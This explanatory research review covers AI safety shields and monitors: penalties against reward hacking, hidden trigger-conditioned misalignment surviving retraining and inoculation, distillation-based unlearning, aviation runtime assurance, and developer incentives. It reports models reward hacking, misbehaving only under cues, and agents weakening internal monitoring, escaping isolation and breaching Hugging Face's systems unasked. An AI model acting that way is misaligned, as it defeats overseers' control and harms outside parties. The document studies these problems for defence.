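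The size of the penalty explains more. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, and an honest attempt that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. If a hack scores one standard deviation above its group's average along the shortcut direction, the subtracted penalty at the strength Wu and Tang used leaves it with 1.5 points, still more than an honest failure earns. The multiplied penalty leaves it with −1.6. At half that strength, the multiplied penalty would leave about 0.9 points, and consistent with this, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0%. As with the monitors in the previous section, a penalty in the update works only if it makes the bad behavior earn less than the alternative.

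Even the best method left a good deal of hacking, whereas models trained without access to the tests hacked only 2.5% and 1.9% of the time when they later had the opportunity.

### What ordinary tests miss after retraining

These comparisons assume that a lower rate on a test means a weaker disposition. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested that assumption in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) on three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in benign data, fine-tuning on benign data afterward, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples. They asked each model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", then asked them again with cues that resembled the harmful training data. With each remedy, some models passed the ordinary test but failed the one with cues.

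#### Mixing in benign data

In one dataset of recipes, every fish recipe included a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was normal. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and scored as well as before on a test of truthfulness. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The model had learned to behave badly on topics other than recipes, but only when the prompt mentioned something related to the sea.

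A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which has nothing to do with security or harm:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with the cue | GPT-4.1 with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. So a developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong with a model trained mostly on insecure code. With the cue, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment, and even 5% produced some misaligned answers. On individual questions, the rate sometimes peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, so testing a few mixtures wouldn't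 reliably reveal the worst one.

The overall rate of misaligned answers depends on what users ask. For GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, assuming that every code-like prompt has the same effect as the cue, the rate is at most about 0.6% if 1% of prompts are code-like. If half of them are, as they might be in a programming tool, the rate is about 11%.

#### Benign training afterward

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. Afterward, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding cue, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

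As they say, ordinary tests would miss this failure, but it is also by far their mildest result. A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, while a model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% benign data gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time under the same cue. In this case, later training seems to have removed most of the disposition, including the part that ordinary tests don't reveal.

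#### Inoculation prompting

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the bad behavior to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is in use. For example, they might begin every example of insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Since insecure code fits that prompt, the model can fit the data by learning to follow the prompt, and its behavior without it changes less. Preventative steering uses the same idea with a vector instead of words.

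In the earlier experiment with perfect labels, deleting an instruction from the prompt made hacking worse, which is a reason to expect inoculation to help. It does help on ordinary questions, but Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious" prompt still gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

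In the most extreme case, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 whose answers to personal questions matched facts about Hitler, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. Those 90 all shared an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten said it at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent, but models in which the inoculation had worked said it almost every time when the instruction was present. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of its words. Results varied greatly from model to model. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only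 prompts very close to it brought the behavior back.

A related method trains the model on requests for insecure code that give a legitimate reason, such as a security class. Earlier research reported no misalignment in models trained this way. Dubiński and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 7.1% in GPT-4.1 when the test questions also mentioned a class, but only 0.3% in GPT-4o.

#### When the boundary is less of a problem

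Most of these models learned from text written by another model or a person. Inoculation left less misalignment when the model had generated the training answers itself. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When that prompt was used again after training, 21.6% of its replies to the eight open questions were misaligned if the training answers came from another model, compared with 11.6% if they were its own. After training on its own answers, harmless prompts with similar wording no longer had any effect. Using self-generated answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but not Qwen3-32B.

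Including reasoning traces in the training data also helped. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when a model without reasoning had written the training answers, and 3.1% of the time when the data included a model's full written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But the rate was only 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept just the final answers and the empty markers that had surrounded it, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than the explanation.

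#### Anthropic's reward-hacking study

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same pattern in a more realistic setting. They studied models that had learned to hack their rewards during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Dubiński and colleagues recount that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misaligned behavior on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

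Inoculation worked better there than in the smaller experiments. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic reported that it had begun using the technique to train Claude. One possible reason for the better result is that the models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing throughout, both of which had reduced misalignment in the smaller experiments. Another is that reward hacking may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code or Hitler's biography is. But the models were tested without the inoculation prompt, so the 75% to 90% figure doesn't measure how they behave when a similar prompt appears in use.

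When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the permission to finished transcripts and fine-tuned on those, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests. Editing the prompts in a shielded system's old logs may therefore not make them safe for training.

A shield on the model's outputs can block harmful answers caused by this kind of hidden tendency even if nobody knows which words in a prompt trigger them, because it checks the answers themselves. Retraining fixes only the situations it reaches, and developers who don't know the trigger words can't deliberately include them in training. If the shield keeps a log, developers can also look for what the blocked prompts have in common.

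### Closing the gap once the cue is known

Misalignment is easier to train away when the cue that triggers it is known. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers that inoculated models gave without the inoculation prompt, then trained the models to give the same answers with it. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt also produced less misalignment.

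The test had only 40 answers per model in each condition, so even zero misaligned answers would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The method also relies on the model behaving well without the cue, and Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work in which consistency training reinforced a model's existing misalignment.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token to serve as a cue that would never occur by accident. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in the context the token names, but behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in every system prompt. Without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but not the documents. Misalignment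 on other subjects was 17%, compared with 41%.

These are real reductions, but ordinary inoculation prompting did better. The results also didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Using an invented word as the token didn't fully confine the misalignment to prompts containing it, because prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts brought some of it back without the token.

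### Can a new model learn the corrected behavior?

If a shielded system behaves well, a developer could train a new model to imitate it and then switch the shield off. This kind of distillation worked well for the robot teams described earlier. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the result depends on the new model's starting weights.

Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. To remove the first model's Korean, they trained it to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They then trained both models on Korean. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to reproduce the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The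 same thing happened in arithmetic when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Two models can behave almost identically on every available test and still respond very differently to further training. A model that matches the outputs of a safe system may therefore still retain in its weights what made it unsafe.

In practice, developers don't have a perfect model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used three standard *unlearning* methods, which suppress an ability by fine-tuning, and then distilled each suppressed model into a fresh one. The fresh models were considerably harder to retrain in the unwanted ability, and some came close to a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The results depended on the quality of the suppressed model. In arithmetic, the weakest result came from one that had lost too much addition and subtraction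 and kept too much multiplication and division.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the existing weights and repairing them by distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise.

β sets the scale of the noise. A larger α destroys more of the old model, which makes the unwanted ability harder to recover but increases the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest settings, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

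The results were less clear on a more realistic task, removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The method again made relearning harder, but the model's general knowledge score fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

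They didn't test whether this works for a shield. They removed abilities, whereas a shield usually restrains a tendency. A coding agent must still be able to delete files, so its successor needs to learn when not to. The training data would have to include plenty of situations in which the shield stepped in, as the robots' training data did. As with reused logs, the successor would also inherit the shield's mistakes.

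Training from random weights may also make subliminal learning less likely, but few developers would train a large model that way for that reason alone. Many already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, though, and Lee and colleagues point out that adding unlearning beforehand then takes little extra compute. These developers could generate the training data with the shield on, then test the smaller model with the shield off, using both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble those on which the old model misbehaved.

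## Do engineers and developers come to rely on the shield?

A developer whose shield will always be running has less reason to retrain the model behind it. Aerospace engineers have openly accepted this tradeoff for decades. They design systems to rely on the shield, and they verify it far more strictly than the controller it supervises.

### An uncertified controller with a certified backup

The simplex shields described above come from the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Engineers certify two parts in advance: the backup controller and the decision module that switches control to it. They leave the main controller uncertified because it is often too complicated to verify.

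*Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The plane's main controller delivers highly optimized behavior in a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the plane within the limits of that simpler design.

The safety argument is a short induction. Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe, and suppose that:

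1. the aircraft starts in S;
2. the monitor passes an action only if the next state is also in S;
3. whenever the monitor rejects an action, the backup takes over and keeps the aircraft in S.

The aircraft then never leaves S. None of the three premises mentions the main controller, so the conclusion holds even if that controller proposes a crash at every step. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) likewise says that learned components "may still contain surprises", but that the architecture keeps those surprises from affecting safety.

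The argument therefore establishes nothing about the controller's disposition. It doesn't guarantee good performance either, since the backup would fly the whole way if the controller proposed only crashes. It also covers only the hazards that engineers included when they defined S, so if S covers only collisions with the ground, the aircraft can still hit another aircraft.

Engineers disagree about how much to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Another school makes no assumptions about the backup. Its monitor checks each planned trajectory during the flight and keeps the latest one that passed, so the aircraft can always fall back on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues,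 2021) proves that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup. It applies the method to simulated groups of F-16s in which neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, and the aircraft provably avoided collisions. Engineers who use this method still have to trust the checker and its model of flight.

### What the aviation standard requires

The standards organization ASTM wrote this approach into F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), which covered only unmanned aircraft. The standard helps an applicant give the aviation authority evidence that runtime assurance keeps the aircraft's flight behavior acceptably safe, whatever complex functions are on board.

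The next edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is no longer limited to unmanned aircraft. It offers runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that engineers haven't assured, which can include commercial off-the-shelf functions whose makers didn't follow aerospace processes. ASTM instead sets requirements for the shield, including how engineers determine the safe boundaries and how much the shield covers, and the shield's own components must meet a design-assurance standard. Regulators and manufacturers have helped develop the approach. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explain the philosophy behind the standard's second revision, include engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing.

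This is the most explicit form of reliance on the shield, because the standard exists partly to spare engineers the work of assuring the controller. AI developers can rely on a shield in the same way only if the premises of the induction hold for their systems.

### The same argument applied to a language-model agent

The set S is the hardest premise to meet. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule from the smaller set of states that are also recoverable. An aircraft diving toward a mountain may have broken no rule yet, even though no maneuver can save it. An agent halfway through converting a company's database may be in a similar position, since stopping and continuing could both lose data. Engineers can calculate the aircraft's recoverable set from its equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for the agent, and whether a deletion does any harm may depend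 on what the user wanted.

A language-model agent's backup is usually to stop, ask a person or restore an earlier copy of the files. This works well for many coding tasks, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The backup also has to act in time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. An agent issuing one command per second could issue 35 more before it was halted. Output from OpenAI's most capable research models also stops if the halting system becomes unavailable.

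Aircraft monitors rely on sensors that the controller can't alter. A software agent may be able to change the logs, permissions or network settings that its monitor depends on, as OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's internal monitoring. Earlier, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

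If the premises of the aviation argument held exactly, it would apply even to a controller that adapts to its monitor, because the induction covers every possible controller. Adaptation matters when the monitor's reliability is a measured percentage. Anthropic estimates that its classifier misses 17% of overreaching actions, based on one sample of 52. A model that had learned to get around the classifier would produce different actions, and the estimate wouldn't apply to them. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now tests its barriers against a version of this problem by having teams of its models try to escape.

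*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for physical systems that contain large general-purpose models, where complete verification is infeasible. It treats runtime assurance as a complement to testing rather than a replacement. Engineers test the system to learn how it fails, then use the results to set the monitor's thresholds. If developers stopped testing the model, the monitor would eventually be calibrated to an older version of the model.

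### Do people become careless behind protective automation?

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched for engine faults. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed one. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When watching for faults was their only task, volunteers caught the failures efficiently in both conditions. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from doing other work alongside automation with constant reliability, which is also how many people use a coding agent.

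The testers who approved an agent's actions in Anthropic's experiment also became less careful, and after 50 requests they caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer with that catch rate checked whatever got past a shield that misses 17% of unsafe actions, the combined miss rate would be 0.17 × 0.95, or about 16%. A developer who counted on that reviewer as the last line of defense would get almost no extra protection.

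Aviation provides cases on both sides. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot had expected the automatic throttle to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, but it was in a mode that didn't provide that protection. US investigators concluded that the crew had relied too much on automation they didn't fully understand.

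The opposite case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin and began installing in F-16s in 2014. It compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot isn't reacting, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up and returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system recovered the jet from its dive. Carelessness can't offset the benefit of saves like this one, because the pilot is unconscious.

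The design also gives pilots little reason to rely on the system. It acts only at the last moment and with a violent maneuver, so nobody would routinely use it to avoid hills. A coding shield that quietly redirects an agent many times an hour is much easier to take for granted. But a count of saves doesn't measure whether conscious pilots fly closer to the ground than they used to. Measuring that would require comparing dangerous approaches per flying hour before and after installation.

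### Rules on testing without the safeguards

Developers test models with some safeguards removed, and some rules call for it. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models but doesn't specify which safeguards should be on. Signatories to the accompanying voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to give outside evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

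OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies both laws. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models that only its staff use, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

Most of this testing is meant to measure what a model *can* do. The version with the fewest mitigations is often a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to comply with nearly any request. That makes it useful for estimating how much a criminal could get out of the technology. But it has different weights from the released model, so it doesn't show how often the released model would propose something unsafe with its shield switched off.

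A developer can also meet the requirements of OpenAI's main safety thresholds by improving the shield and leaving the model alone. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Stronger safeguards don't change that classification, since the capability is still there, but they do count toward reducing the risk.

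Testing without safeguards also has risks. Testers had reduced the safeguards on OpenAI's models to measure their full cyber abilities when the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Testers therefore need containment that is separate from the safeguard they remove. OpenAI concluded from the incident that isolated computing environments weren't enough containment on their own.

#### If the model gets worse and the shield holds

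Suppose a new model attempts twice as many unsafe actions as its predecessor, but a better shield keeps actual harm within the developer's limits. Under a rule based only on the risk that remains with the shield in place, the developer could release the model.

OpenAI's practice is stricter than such a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats alignment testing and close monitoring as separate parts of internal deployment. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, according to EconoTimes. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. A much worse model could fail this review even with a very good monitor, depending on how much deterioration the reviewers would tolerate.

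OpenAI has also repaired a model after discovering bad behavior in use. Besides adding a new monitor for its long-running model, it reduced the model's tendency to take unwanted actions. It built new tests from the real incidents and found that models which improved on these tests behaved more safely in production. But staff had seen the shielded system fail, so this case is weaker evidence about what a developer would do if the shield caught everything.

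Safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough to run, would settle whether engineers and developers rely on the shield. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and includes guidelines for investigating misaligned behavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as aviation's is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aviation engineer can leave the controller out of the safety argument because the other premises are strong. OpenAI's premises are weaker, so its argument also needs evidence about the model.

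### Does a good shield weaken the incentive to fix the model?

In the simplest economic argument, it does. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 unsafe proposals a year, each one that gets through costs its developer $10,000, and $1 million of research would halve the number of proposals:

| Shield | Harmful actions without the research | Harmful actions with it | Yearly saving from the research |
|---|---|---|---|
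| Misses 17% | 340 | 170 | $1,700,000 |
| Misses 1.7% | 34 | 17 | $170,000 |

Over a single year, the research saves more than it costs behind the weaker shield but not behind the stronger one. A developer who considered only these costs would upgrade the shield and leave the model as it was. Improving either the shield or the model reduces the value of any given improvement to the other.

However, the developer who skips the repair still runs the safer system, with 34 harmful actions instead of 170. Repair becomes the safer choice if the model often runs without its shield, for instance in another product. If a share u of the unsafe proposals goes unchecked, the repaired model behind the old shield causes 170(1 − u) + 1,000u harmful actions, and the unrepaired model behind the new shield causes 34(1 − u) + 2,000u. The unrepaired model does more harm once u passes about 12%.

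Interruptions can restore some of the incentive because they cost money too. The stronger shield would block 1,966 of the 2,000 proposals, and the research would prevent half of those blocks. If each block cost the developer more than about $840, the research would pay for itself again. A block might cost that much if it stopped an expensive job overnight, but not if the agent found a safer route within seconds. So a shield that corrects the model smoothly may weaken the incentive more than one that stops the work.

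#### Anthropic's pauses

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, a kind of shield, which weren't yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

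A company that can't release a model until its classifiers improve may have a strong commercial reason to work on them, and could give less attention to the model's own tendencies. But these classifiers mainly guard against misuse by people, which is partly a separate problem from the model's tendencies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) links misuse to developers' safeguards, and loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

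Anthropic also put resources into the model itself. It delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists alignment research beside monitoring and secure research environments. Neither company has publicly treated shields as a reason to stop working on the models themselves. We can't tell from these announcements whether they would have done more of that work with weaker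 shields.

Commercial pressure may also be less one-sided than the table implies. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread because job candidates, and sometimes customers, favor companies that adopt them. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for pausing a model release either, at least at first, and its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But a company is less likely to gain reputation from reducing unsafe proposals behind a shield than from pausing a release, because outsiders can't see the reduction unless the company publishes it.

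In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the superintelligent systems it is racing to build, and he rejects the idea that careful operation is enough. On this view, success with current shields is dangerous partly because it encourages developers to expect future shields to work too.

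Regulation could change the incentive. Amodei proposes blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Johnson reports that he prefers this to limits on computing power because it would reward companies for building safer technology. If regulators tested only the shielded system, though, a company could pass by buying a better filter. Testing the model without its shield as well would require the company to improve the model too.

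Both sides of this dispute have so far relied on arguments and individual cases rather than measurements. Measuring the effect would require data on how often the model attempts unsafe actions without the shield, using the same tasks across many versions, along with the date of every shield upgrade and the effort spent on repairing the model. If repairs slowed after upgrades, that would support the worry that developers come to rely on the shield, though a company might also slow repairs because the model had become safe enough. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic with employee-like access, including the testing organization METR, would be in a good position to collect this data.
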